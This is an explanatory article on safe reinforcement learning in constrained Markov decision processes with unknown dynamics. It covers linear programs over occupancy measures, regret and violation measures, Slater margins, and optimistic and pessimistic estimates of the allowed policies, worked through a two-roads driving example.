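# Reinforcement learning under constraints when the dynamics are unknown: why it is harder than unconstrained learning, and how safe RL methods respond

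## What is a constrained decision problem?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new situation. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do. For example, a self-driving car should arrive quickly but must not crash, and a program that bids in advertising auctions should win them without emptying its account (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*). Similarly, a network of wireless sensors has to do its work within a limit on average power consumption (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*).

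In the hard version of the problem, the agent does not know in advance how its actions change the world, so it does not know which behaviors stay within the limits. It helps to start with the easy version, in which the agent knows everything and only has to plan.

### The model

The standard model of an unconstrained problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has $S$ states and $A$ actions. The agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps, each episode starting from the same state $s_1$. At step $h$, the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, and moves to the next state $s'$ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$. These transition probabilities are the dynamics. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action (and here on the step number).

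A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting. For every state and step it gives the probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ of each action, and it is deterministic if it always puts the whole probability on one action. The value of a policy is its expected total reward over an episode,

$$V_r^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where the average runs over both the chance in the dynamics and the chance in the policy.

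A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, attaches a second number to each state and action, a cost $c_h(s,a)$, also between 0 and 1. It also sets a budget $\alpha$ for the expected total cost of an episode. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi} \; V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \alpha .$$

There may be several constraints, each with its own cost and budget. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as reducing delays while increasing throughput. Some authors set a minimum on a second reward instead of a maximum on a cost, but changing the sign converts one form into the other. Some discount future rewards instead of stopping after $H$ steps, which changes the formulas more but not the basic structure.

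The budget limits an average, so a policy with an expected cost of 0.1 collisions per trip meets a budget of 0.1 even though it will still collide on some trips.

### Two roads

Suppose a driver can reach a destination by two roads. The shortcut gives a reward of 1 but leads to a hazard with probability 0.2. The slow road gives a reward of 0 and never leads to the hazard. This is a CMDP with two steps and three states (start, hazard, clear). The driver chooses a road at the start and has nothing to decide at the second step, where the cost is 1 in the hazard state and 0 in the clear state. The cost budget is 0.1.

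A policy here is a single number $x$, the probability of taking the shortcut. Its expected reward is $x$ and its expected cost is $0.2x$. The budget requires $0.2x \le 0.1$, so $x$ can be at most 0.5. Since reward rises with $x$, the best allowed policy takes the shortcut half the time, for an expected reward of 0.5. Without the budget, the driver would always take the shortcut, for an expected reward of 1.

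Only two policies are deterministic. Always taking the shortcut has an expected cost of 0.2, double the budget, and always taking the slow road earns nothing. The best deterministic policy within the budget therefore earns 0, while a randomised policy can earn 0.5. Vaswani and colleagues point out that an ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, whereas the optimal policy in a CMDP may need to be random.

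Besides sometimes requiring randomisation, the best policy under constraints can depend on where the process starts, whereas an unconstrained MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows this with a two-state example. From the left-hand state the agent can stay, for a reward and cost of 0, or move right, for a reward and cost of 1. In the right-hand state it can only stay, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1 (a credit). Only the first step counts, and expected cost can be at most zero. If the process starts on the left with probability $\beta$ greater than one half, the best policy there moves right with probability $(1-\beta)/\beta$, which is one third when $\beta$ is 0.75 and two thirds when $\beta$ is 0.6. The best behaviour on the left therefore depends on how often the process starts on the right, even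 though the agent has no decision to make there.

The usual way of solving MDPs is backward induction, which finds the best action in every state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on to the start. It works because the best continuation from a state does not depend on what might have happened elsewhere (Bellman's optimality principle). This principle can fail under a budget that covers the whole episode, because cost that the agent incurs in one state leaves less for the others. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) conclude in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that one cannot simply pick the greedy action in each state, and needs a method that optimizes over all the states together.

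### Occupancy measures and the linear program

That method starts from a change of variables. Instead of describing a policy by what it does in each state, describe it by how often it ends up doing each thing. The occupancy measure of a policy is the vector of probabilities

$$q_h(s,a) = \Pr(s_h = s,\ a_h = a \mid P, \pi),$$

one entry for each state, action and step, $SAH$ entries in all. Both reward and cost are linear in this vector. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expected reward at step $h$ is each possible reward times the probability of receiving it, so

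$$V_r^{\pi} = \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}[r_h(s_h,a_h)] = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a).$$

Replacing $r$ with $c$ in the same two lines gives $V_c^{\pi} = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a)$. Both values are linear in $q$ but not in the policy, because the chance of reaching a given state at step 3 involves products of the action probabilities at steps 1 and 2. Working with $q$ avoids these products of unknowns, which make optimisation awkward.

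Not every vector of numbers is an occupancy measure, though. The probability of being in a state at step $h$ has to equal the probability that flowed into it from step $h-1$, and these flow constraints are linear as well. Efroni and colleagues write out the resulting planning problem, which in reward-maximising form is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{q}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, r_h(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\, c_h(s,a) \le \alpha && \text{(cost)}\\
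& \sum_{a} q_1(s,a) = 1 \text{ if } s = s_1, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise} && \text{(start)}\\
& \sum_{a} q_h(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} P_{h-1}(s \mid s',a')\, q_{h-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for } h \ge 2 && \text{(flow)}\\
& q_h(s,a) \ge 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a linear program: a linear objective under linear equalities and inequalities, a class of problem for which efficient solvers have existed for decades. Once a solver returns $q$, the policy follows by division,

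$$\pi_h(a \mid s) = \frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_{b} q_h(s,b)},$$

and in a state that $q$ never visits any choice of action will do. Call the vectors that satisfy all the constraints the admissible set. The dynamics $P$ appear inside the flow constraints, which is why an agent that does not know $P$ cannot write this set down.

For the two roads, let $x$ and $y$ be the entries for taking the shortcut and the slow road at the start, and let $u$ and $v$ be the entries for being in the hazard and clear states at step 2. The program maximises $x$ subject to $x + y = 1$, $u = 0.2x$, $v = 0.8x + y$ and $u \le 0.1$, with all four variables nonnegative. The solution is $x = y = 0.5$, $u = 0.1$, $v = 0.9$. The probability of taking the shortcut is $x/(x + y) = 0.5$, which is the coin toss.

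The linear program also limits how much a policy needs to randomise. If it has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of non-zero entries is at most the number of equations plus the number of cost constraints that hold exactly. Each state the policy can reach has one equation and needs at least one action, so each cost constraint can add at most one extra action. With one constraint, a policy therefore needs to randomise in at most one state at one step. The abstract of *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (*Operations Research*, 1989) states the matching result for long-run average rewards: a policy never needs to randomise in more states than there are constraints.

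An engineer may object to even one random choice in a policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions accountability, reproducibility and explainability as reasons to want a deterministic policy in a car or on a website. Requiring one can lower the reward and also makes the problem harder to compute. The post proves that checking whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it in reasonable time on every large instance. If random policies are allowed, the same check involves only linear constraints.

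### How much room the budget leaves

Some CMDPs leave plenty of room under the budget and others hardly any. The usual measure is the Slater margin,

$$\zeta = \max_{\pi} \big(\alpha - V_c^{\pi}\big),$$

the largest amount by which any policy can stay below the budget. On the two roads the safest policy always drives slowly, at zero cost, so $\zeta = 0.1 - 0 = 0.1$. If the slow road itself led to the hazard with probability 0.08, the margin would shrink to 0.02. With several constraints the margin is the largest slack that one policy can have on all of them at once, which Stradi and colleagues write as a maximum over policies of the smallest slack. A policy far below one budget and exactly at another counts as having none.

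When $\zeta$ is positive, the problem satisfies Slater's condition, a standard assumption in optimisation that most CMDP theory relies on. When $\zeta$ is zero, every policy that meets the constraints exactly reaches at least one limit, so even a tiny error in estimating a cost can put the policy over that limit.

### Regret and violation

Now let the agent learn over $K$ episodes, running a policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$ and changing it as data comes in. Two kinds of loss build up. Regret is the reward forgone against the best policy $\pi^*$ that meets the constraints:

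$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_r^{\pi^*} - V_r^{\pi_k}\big).$$

No term of this sum can be negative in an ordinary MDP, because no policy has a higher expected return than the optimal one, but in a CMDP an agent can outperform $\pi^*$ by violating the constraints. For example, a driver who always takes the shortcut has a regret of −0.5 per episode, so low regret can't be interpreted without also checking the cost.

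There are two ways of adding up the cost side. Net violation lets safe episodes pay for unsafe ones, and positive violation does not:

$$\text{Net}(K) = \Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_c^{\pi_k} - \alpha\big)\Big]_+ , \qquad \text{Positive}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[V_c^{\pi_k} - \alpha\big]_+ ,$$

where $[z]_+$ stands for $z$ if it is positive and 0 if not. The only difference is whether the clipping happens after the sum or inside it. The literature has several names for the pair: Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, speak of soft and hard violation, and others of weak and strong regret. Positive violation is never smaller than net violation, so a bound on the positive kind also bounds the net kind, but not the other way round.

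The gap between them can be as wide as it gets. Here are four drivers over 1,000 episodes on the two roads:

| Driver | Regret | Net violation | Positive violation | Expected hazards met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the slow road | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always the shortcut | −500 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Shortcut and slow road in turn | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Fair coin in every episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

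The driver who alternates scores perfectly on regret and net violation, but runs a policy at double the budget in every other episode. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues call this the cancellation of errors and do not accept such behaviour as safe. Stradi and colleagues likewise point out that avoiding a car collision today does not undo yesterday's crash.

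That seems right for crashes. It is less obviously right for electricity or money, where using less one day makes up for using more on another, and Zhou and colleagues describe net violation as the standard notion for such budgets. The last two rows of the table also raise a doubt. The alternating driver and the coin-tossing driver meet the same number of hazards on average, and positive violation separates them only because it scores each episode's policy before the coin lands. It therefore measures whether the agent ran an acceptable policy in each episode, not how much harm was done.

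Most results about learning are stated as growth rates. A quantity is $\tilde{O}(f)$ if it grows no faster than a constant times $f$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and $\Omega(f)$ if it grows at least as fast as a constant times $f$. A typical guarantee bounds both regret and violation by $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{K})$ over $K$ episodes, so the average of each per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$.

The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on which violation it bounds. Müller and colleagues observe that if positive violation is $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{K})$, then at most $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{K}/\varepsilon)$ episodes can exceed the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more, because each of them adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the total. For example, if the total is exactly $\sqrt{K}$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, up to 2,000 of 10,000 episodes (20%) may be that unsafe, and up to 20,000 of a million (2%). A bound on net violation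 does not limit the number of unsafe episodes in this way, as the alternating driver shows.

The total violation also depends on whether the sum includes exploratory actions, which can do real harm, such as when a robot hits a wall. The learning algorithm of Zhou and colleagues outputs one policy per episode but mixes in extra exploratory actions when it collects data. Its net violation grows as $\sqrt{K}$ for the output policies alone and as $K^{3/4}$ when the exploratory actions are included.

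### Three things "safe" can mean

People who ask for safe reinforcement learning may want quite different things, which causes much of the apparent disagreement between published results.

The weakest requirement applies only to the policy the agent returns after learning. That policy should be nearly optimal, $V_r^{\pi} \ge V_r^{\pi^*} - \varepsilon$, and safe in one of two senses that Vaswani and colleagues distinguish. Relaxed feasibility lets it exceed the budget slightly, $V_c^{\pi} \le \alpha + \varepsilon$, while strict feasibility requires $V_c^{\pi} \le \alpha$. In the two-roads example with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the relaxed version allows any probability of taking the shortcut from 0.45 to 0.75, and the strict version allows only 0.45 to 0.5, a range six times narrower. Neither version limits what happens during learning, which is fine in a simulator but much less acceptable on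 a real road.

A stronger requirement is that total violation during learning, whether net or positive, stay small. Usually "small" means growing more slowly than $K$, though *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) also considers a net violation that stays below a fixed number however long learning continues. Low regret and low net violation also give a good final policy. Running one of the $K$ policies, picked at random, gives an expected cost that exceeds the budget by at most the net violation divided by $K$. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) similarly uses bounds on regret and violation to derive a result on how many episodes a good final policy requires.

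The strictest of the three allows no violation in any episode. Since the agent learns from random data nobody can promise this with certainty, so Liu and colleagues ask for it with high probability:

$$\Pr\big(V_c^{\pi_k} \le \alpha \ \text{ for all } k = 1,\dots,K\big) \ge 1 - \delta ,$$

for a small $\delta$ chosen in advance. This covers the very first episode, when the agent has seen nothing yet. Even so, it is a demand on expected cost. The driver who tosses a fair coin every morning satisfies it perfectly and meets the hazard on one trip in ten.

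## Why do unknown dynamics make the set of allowed policies unknown?

An agent that knows the dynamics can check any policy against the budget before running it by computing the policy's occupancy measure, multiplying by the costs and comparing the total with $\alpha$. An agent that does not know the dynamics cannot compute the occupancy measure, so it has to judge policies from data, which it collects by running policies that may themselves be over the budget.

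### The allowed set is a function of the dynamics

In ordinary reinforcement learning every policy is allowed. A wrong model can lead the agent to a worse policy, which costs reward, but never to a forbidden one. With a budget, the allowed policies form the set

$$\Pi_{\text{safe}}(P) = \{\pi : V_c^{\pi}(P) \le \alpha\},$$

and $P$ is part of the definition. *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024) defines its safe policies in this way, for an agent that knows the reward and constraint functions but not $P$. The agent can therefore know exactly what every action costs in every state and still not know which policies it may run.

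On the two roads, suppose the driver knows that a hazard costs 1 but has to estimate the probability $p$ that the shortcut leads to it. The true value is 0.2. Without a budget, the driver never needs this number, because the shortcut earns 1 and the slow road earns 0 whatever $p$ is. With a budget of 0.1, the best rate of taking the shortcut is $0.1/p$ (or 1, if $p$ is below 0.1), so a driver who trusts an estimate gets these results:

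| Estimate of $p$ | Shortcut rate | Regret per episode | True expected cost | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.18 | 0.556 | −0.056 | 0.111 | 0.011 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |

An estimate that is too low breaks the constraint, and one that is too high wastes reward.

The example makes unconstrained learning look easier than it usually is, since in most MDPs the reward also depends on where actions lead. Suppose there is no budget, but each hazard takes away 4 units of reward. The shortcut is then worth $1 - 4p$, and the driver should take it whenever $p$ is below 0.25. Estimates of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 all lead to the correct decision, while an estimate of 0.26 leads to the wrong one and loses 0.2 units of reward per trip. Unconstrained learning therefore also requires knowledge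 of the dynamics, but often only enough to rank the actions, whereas a driver with a binding budget needs to know the value of $p$ itself.

The set of valid occupancy measures is also unknown in unconstrained learning, because the flow constraints contain $P$ with or without a budget. Without a budget, this causes no problem, because the agent only has to pick a policy, and any policy it runs in the real environment produces a valid occupancy measure. With a budget and known costs, the agent knows which occupancy measures satisfy the budget, namely those with $\sum q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a) \le \alpha$, but it doesn't know which occupancy measure a given policy will produce.

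### There may be no allowed policy

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that whether a permissible policy exists is a trivial question when there are no constraints. With constraints and known dynamics, the linear program answers it. When the dynamics are estimated, the linear program can indicate that a permissible policy exists when none does, or that none exists when one does.

In the variant where the slow road also leads to the hazard, with probability 0.08, the Slater margin is only 0.02. If the driver already knows that the shortcut is over the budget and tries the slow road 100 times, the expected number of hazards is 8. But if the driver meets 11 or more, the estimated probability exceeds 0.1 and the estimated problem has no solution. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of this is about 18%. If the true probability were 0.12, no allowed policy would exist,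 but the driver would wrongly conclude that one did about 33% of the time.

Efroni and colleagues deal with the second error by assuming that some policy meets the constraints, though the agent doesn't know which. They deal with the first by planning over all dynamics consistent with the data instead of a single estimate. Their planning problem then always has a solution, but that solution may still be a policy that exceeds the budget.

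How much the agent knows in advance changes what it can promise. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, separate three cases, all with rewards that may change arbitrarily between episodes:

- In a general CMDP, their algorithm keeps positive violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes.
- If a policy strictly below the budget exists but the agent doesn't know it, total positive violation stays below a constant.
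- If the agent knows such a policy, it can meet the constraints in every episode with high probability.

In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026), knowing a safe policy means having a policy and an upper bound on each of its expected costs, with every bound below the budget. The gap between bound and budget is the baseline margin $d$, which the agent knows. The Slater margin $\zeta$ is at least as large, but the agent does not know it. For example, a driver may be sure from long experience that the slow road leads to the hazard at most 9% of the time. That gives $d = 0.01$, even though the true margin is 0.02.

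Some problems have no margin, meaning that no policy stays strictly below the budget and Slater's condition fails. Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, still obtain regret and violation of $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{K})$ in such problems when the costs come from a fixed distribution. For an agent that learns from data collected beforehand, *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that no method can ensure zero violation without Slater's condition.

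Caution also sacrifices more reward when the margin is small. Vaswani and colleagues observe that a small error in the estimated constraint value can make the optimal policy look infeasible and cause a much larger loss of reward. Suppose the driver overestimates the hazard probability of both roads by 0.01. With the original margin of 0.1, the shortcut rate falls from 0.5 to 0.45, a loss of one tenth. With a margin of 0.02, it falls from 0.167 to 0.083, a loss of one half. In both cases, the fraction lost is the error divided by the margin.

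### Unknown costs cause some of the same trouble

The set of allowed policies can also be unknown when the dynamics are known but the costs are not. Zheng and Ratliff (2020) study this case in *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a Mars rover whose movements are predictable but whose surroundings may be unsafe. Their algorithm takes the average observed cost of each action in each state, adds a margin of error that shrinks with experience, and caps the result at 1. An action that has not been tried in a state is therefore assigned the maximum cost. The flow constraints in the planning problem are exact, but the problem may have no solution at first because no policy meets the cost limit under such cautious estimates. Zheng and Ratliff therefore assume a safe baseline policy, which in practice they run until its own cautious cost estimate meets the limit.

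In the two-road example, misjudging the cost of a hazard can have the same effect as misjudging its probability. A driver who knows that $p$ is 0.2 but underestimates the cost of a hazard as 0.9 expects a cost of 0.18 per shortcut. This driver takes the shortcut at a rate of 0.556 and exceeds the budget by 0.011, just like the driver who knew the cost but estimated the probability as 0.18.

Longer problems separate them. If only the costs are unknown, the error in a policy's estimated total cost is

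$$\hat V_c^{\pi} - V_c^{\pi} = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,\big(\hat c_h(s,a) - c_h(s,a)\big).$$

If only the dynamics are unknown, it is

$$\hat V_c^{\pi} - V_c^{\pi} = \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a) \sum_{s'} \big(\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) - P_h(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, \hat V_{c,h+1}^{\pi}(s'),$$

where $\hat V_{c,h+1}^{\pi}(s')$ is the estimated cost from state $s'$ at step $h+1$ to the end of the episode. The second formula is the value difference lemma, a standard tool that also appears in the regret proofs Liu, Li and Yang discuss.

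In the first formula, the agent knows the weights $q_h(s,a)$ because they depend only on the policy and the known dynamics, so it can compute exactly how much weight each policy puts on each unknown cost. In the second formula, the weights depend on the unknown $P$, and each error is multiplied by all the cost that may follow, which can be as large as $H - h$.

To see the effect of the multiplication, suppose the hazard is a breakdown that costs 1 per step for ten steps, and the budget is raised to 1. The best shortcut rate is still 0.5, but a driver who estimates $p$ as 0.18 now exceeds the budget by 0.111 instead of 0.011. The same 0.02 error in the cost of one action at one step changes the total by at most 0.02.

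The dynamics also contain more numbers to learn than the $SAH$ costs, because they consist of $SAH$ probability distributions with $S$ entries each. Vaswani and colleagues treat rewards and costs as known for simplicity, noting that learning them is easier than learning the transitions and does not change the leading terms of their bounds.

Finally, unknown dynamics make it harder to explore carefully. A rover that knows how it moves can plan a route to an untested place through places it has already tested. Without that knowledge, it cannot rule out that an untried action in a tested place will take it somewhere unsafe.

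### The right action depends on risks elsewhere

Backward induction can fail under a budget even when the agent knows the full model. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle, and *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through his example with numbers.

The process runs forever, and the constraint is that the expected share of time in bad states may not exceed 12.5%. From the starting state $x$, the process enters one of two branches with equal probability. In one branch, the agent has no decisions to make, earns no reward, and spends 20% of its time in bad states. The other branch leads to a state $y$, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action $a$ leads to a region that pays \$10 per step. Action $b$ leads to a region that pays \$20 per step,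 but the agent spends 10% of its time there in bad states.

An agent that starts at $y$ should choose $b$, since 10% is within the limit. An agent that starts at $x$ and arrives at $y$ must not choose $b$, because the overall share would be $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.15$, which exceeds the limit. It has to choose $a$, even though the two situations are identical from $y$ onwards.

Chong and colleagues recover a form of Bellman's principle by adjusting the limit. The branch without decisions exceeds the limit by 0.075, and since the two branches are equally likely, the branch through $y$ must stay below the limit by the same amount. This lowers the limit at $y$ from 0.125 to 0.05, and $a$ is the best action under the lower limit.

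The adjustment can also loosen a limit. In another of their examples, a person wants to keep the expected frequency of being broke at or below 0.3 and has a small chance of winning a lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan after a win is to squander the money, because a win is so unlikely that what happens afterward hardly affects the average. A budget on an expected cost can therefore leave behavior in rare situations almost unconstrained, which is a reason for caution when using one to prevent rare disasters.

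Haviv preferred to apply the limit to each run, which restores the principle. Chong and colleagues point out that no policy would then be allowed in his example, because half of all runs end up in the branch where 20% of the time is bad. They suggest limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect.

When the dynamics are unknown, the dependence between branches also creates an estimation problem. If the probability of entering the branch without decisions is $w$ instead of one half, action $b$ is allowed if $0.2w + 0.1(1-w) \le 0.125$, that is, if $w \le 0.25$. To act correctly at $y$, the agent therefore needs a good estimate of $w$, the probability at $x$ of moving to a branch that it has not entered and cannot reach from $y$.

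Making the remaining budget part of the state also restores Bellman's principle. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), a policy chooses both an action and a budget for the next step, and a Bellman-type optimality equation holds again. But this adds a continuous variable to the state, and the agent still needs the dynamics to forecast future costs and decide how much budget to pass on.

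### A mistake can look like good performance

An agent that exceeds the budget can have negative regret, and a wrong model can cause this by accident. The driver who estimates $p$ as 0.18 has a regret of −0.056 per episode, and all of the extra reward comes from underestimating a risk.

Estimation errors can also cancel, as safe and unsafe episodes did for the driver who alternated between the roads. If the estimate of $p$ alternates between 0.18 and 0.22, the driver never runs the right policy, yet average regret is −0.005 per episode and average net violation is 0.001.

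For two of their algorithms, Efroni and colleagues therefore also clip each episode's regret at zero before summing, so that reward gained by breaking the constraint in one episode cannot offset reward lost in another. With the alternating estimates, the clipped regret is 0.023 per episode.

### Where the unconstrained proofs break

The best algorithms for unconstrained MDPs have regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, which matches the known lower bound. Liu, Li and Yang explain why the proofs of this rate do not apply to constrained problems.

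Such proofs must bound the gap between a policy's estimated and true value. The value difference lemma gives this gap, with rewards in place of costs. The crude way to bound it is to replace every estimated future value by its maximum, $H$, and add up the absolute errors in the transition probabilities. In an unconstrained MDP, this yields a regret bound of order $\sqrt{S^2AH^4K}$, which is larger than $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ by a factor of $\sqrt{SH}$. With 100 states and 10 steps, the factor is about 32.

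Much of the loss comes from treating the $S$ entries of each distribution separately. After $n$ observations of a transition, the absolute errors of the entries can add up to order $\sqrt{S/n}$. The average of a single function of the next state has an error of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which does not depend on $S$, but only if the function was chosen without using those $n$ observations. In the lemma, the function is the estimated future value $\hat V_{h+1}$, which the agent computes from its data.

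Backward induction solves this in the unconstrained case because it computes $\hat V_{h+1}$ using only the estimated dynamics at steps $h+1$ and later. Conditional on how often the agent visited each state and action, $\hat V_{h+1}$ is independent of the estimate $\hat P_h$, so the smaller error applies.

A constraint removes this independence. The agent picks a policy whose estimated total cost from step 1 stays within the budget, and that total depends on the estimated dynamics at every step. Its actions late in the episode therefore depend on data from early steps, and so do the estimated values. In Haviv's example, the agent's estimate of $w$ at $x$ determines whether it plays $a$ or $b$ at $y$, and so whether the estimated reward from $y$ onwards is \$10 or \$20 per step.

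A different unconstrained proof relies on the inequalities

$$\hat V_h^{\pi_k}(s) \;\ge\; V_h^{*}(s) \;\ge\; V_h^{\pi_k}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and step } h.$$

The first holds because the algorithm deliberately overestimates values. Without a constraint, the second holds because no policy can do better than the optimal one from any point onwards. Liu, Li and Yang note that the second can fail under a constraint because the optimal policy need not be optimal at every step. For example, at $y$, the optimal policy earns \$10 per step, while the forbidden action $b$ earns \$20.

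Liu, Li and Yang replace the constrained problem with a sequence of unconstrained ones, in which backward induction is valid again. When they allow small violations, they recover the rate $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. In that setting, at least, the gap between constrained and unconstrained learning came from the proof method rather than from constraints making learning slower.

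## How can the allowed set be estimated from data?

An agent that starts without knowing the dynamics can record what happens after each action it takes. It can use this record to form a best guess at the dynamics and to find the range of dynamics that fit the data. It can then look for policies that stay within the budget under at least one of the dynamics in that range, or under all of them.

### From counts to plausible dynamics

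Let $n_h(s,a)$ be the number of past episodes in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and let $n_h(s,a,s')$ be the number of those in which $s'$ came next. The empirical transition law is the observed frequency,

$$\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n_h(s,a,s')}{\max\{1,\, n_h(s,a)\}} .$$

A confidence set puts a margin of error around each frequency. Efroni and colleagues take theirs from the empirical Bernstein inequality. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state, action, next state, step and episode satisfies

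$$\big|\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a) - P_h(s' \mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; \beta_h(s,a,s') = 2\sqrt{\frac{\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(1-\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\big)\,L}{n_h(s,a)}} + \frac{14\,L}{3\,n_h(s,a)},$$

where $L = \ln(6SAHK/\delta)$ and a count of zero is replaced by one. Call the set of all dynamics within these margins the plausible set, $\mathcal{B}$. It shrinks as the counts grow.

The bound requires a lot of data because it has to hold for every probability at every time simultaneously. In the two-road example with $K = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $L$ is about 16.5, and the driver needs about 7,000 trips on the shortcut to estimate its hazard probability as $0.2 \pm 0.05$. A textbook 95% interval for a single probability at a single time needs about 250 trips for the same precision.

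The second term matters for rare hazards. If the driver has taken a road 1,000 times and never met a hazard, the first term is zero but the margin is still 0.077, so a hazard probability of 7% remains plausible.

When rewards and costs are also unknown, the agent averages the observed values and puts a margin of order $1/\sqrt{n_h(s,a)}$ around each average. Below, $\tilde r$ is the upper end of the reward estimate and $\tilde c$ is the lower end of the cost estimate. If the agent knows the rewards and costs, $\tilde r = r$ and $\tilde c = c$.

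### Two estimates of the allowed set

With known costs, the plausible set gives two natural estimates of the allowed policies:

$$\Pi_{\text{opt}} = \{\pi : V_c^{\pi}(P') \le \alpha \text{ for some } P' \in \mathcal{B}\}, \qquad \Pi_{\text{pess}} = \{\pi : V_c^{\pi}(P') \le \alpha \text{ for every } P' \in \mathcal{B}\}.$$

The optimistic estimate admits a policy if any plausible dynamics would make it safe. The pessimistic estimate admits it only if all of them do. Whenever $\mathcal{B}$ contains the true $P$,

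$$\Pi_{\text{pess}} \subseteq \Pi_{\text{safe}}(P) \subseteq \Pi_{\text{opt}} .$$

Both inclusions follow from the definitions. A policy that is safe under every plausible $P'$ is safe under $P$, and a policy that is safe under $P$ is safe under at least one plausible $P'$.

Suppose the driver knows that the shortcut's hazard probability lies between 0.15 and 0.25. An optimistic driver plans with 0.15 and takes the shortcut at a rate of $0.1/0.15 = 2/3$. The true expected cost is then $0.2 \times 2/3 = 0.133$, which exceeds the budget by 0.033. A pessimistic driver plans with 0.25, takes the shortcut at a rate of 0.4 and has a true expected cost of 0.08. This driver is safe but gives up 0.1 of the reward that the best allowed policy earns. Both errors fade as the interval narrows:

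| Interval for $p$ | Optimistic rate | Excess over budget | Pessimistic rate | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.033 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.556 | 0.011 | 0.455 | 0.045 |
| 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.526 | 0.005 | 0.476 | 0.024 |

The pessimistic estimate can also be empty even when some policy satisfies the true constraint. In the variant where the slow road has a hazard probability of 0.08, if the driver knows only that this number lies between 0.04 and 0.12, every mixture of the two roads has a worst-case cost of at least 0.12, so the pessimistic estimate allows no policy. The optimistic driver would still take the shortcut at a rate of 0.545, more than three times the correct rate of 0.167.

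For an agent with no data, every transition probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The optimistic estimate then contains every policy, and the pessimistic estimate contains none unless the costs are too low to exceed the budget under any dynamics. Methods that avoid all violations therefore start from a baseline policy known to be safe.

Optimism also directs exploration by making actions with uncertain consequences look better than they are. The agent takes these actions more often and collects data that correct its estimates, but this means it learns about risks partly by taking them.

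### A linear program over policies and dynamics

To use the optimistic estimate, the agent has to choose a policy and plausible dynamics together. The linear program from the known-dynamics case can't be used unchanged, because its flow constraints multiply $P$ by $q$, and that product is not linear when both are unknown.

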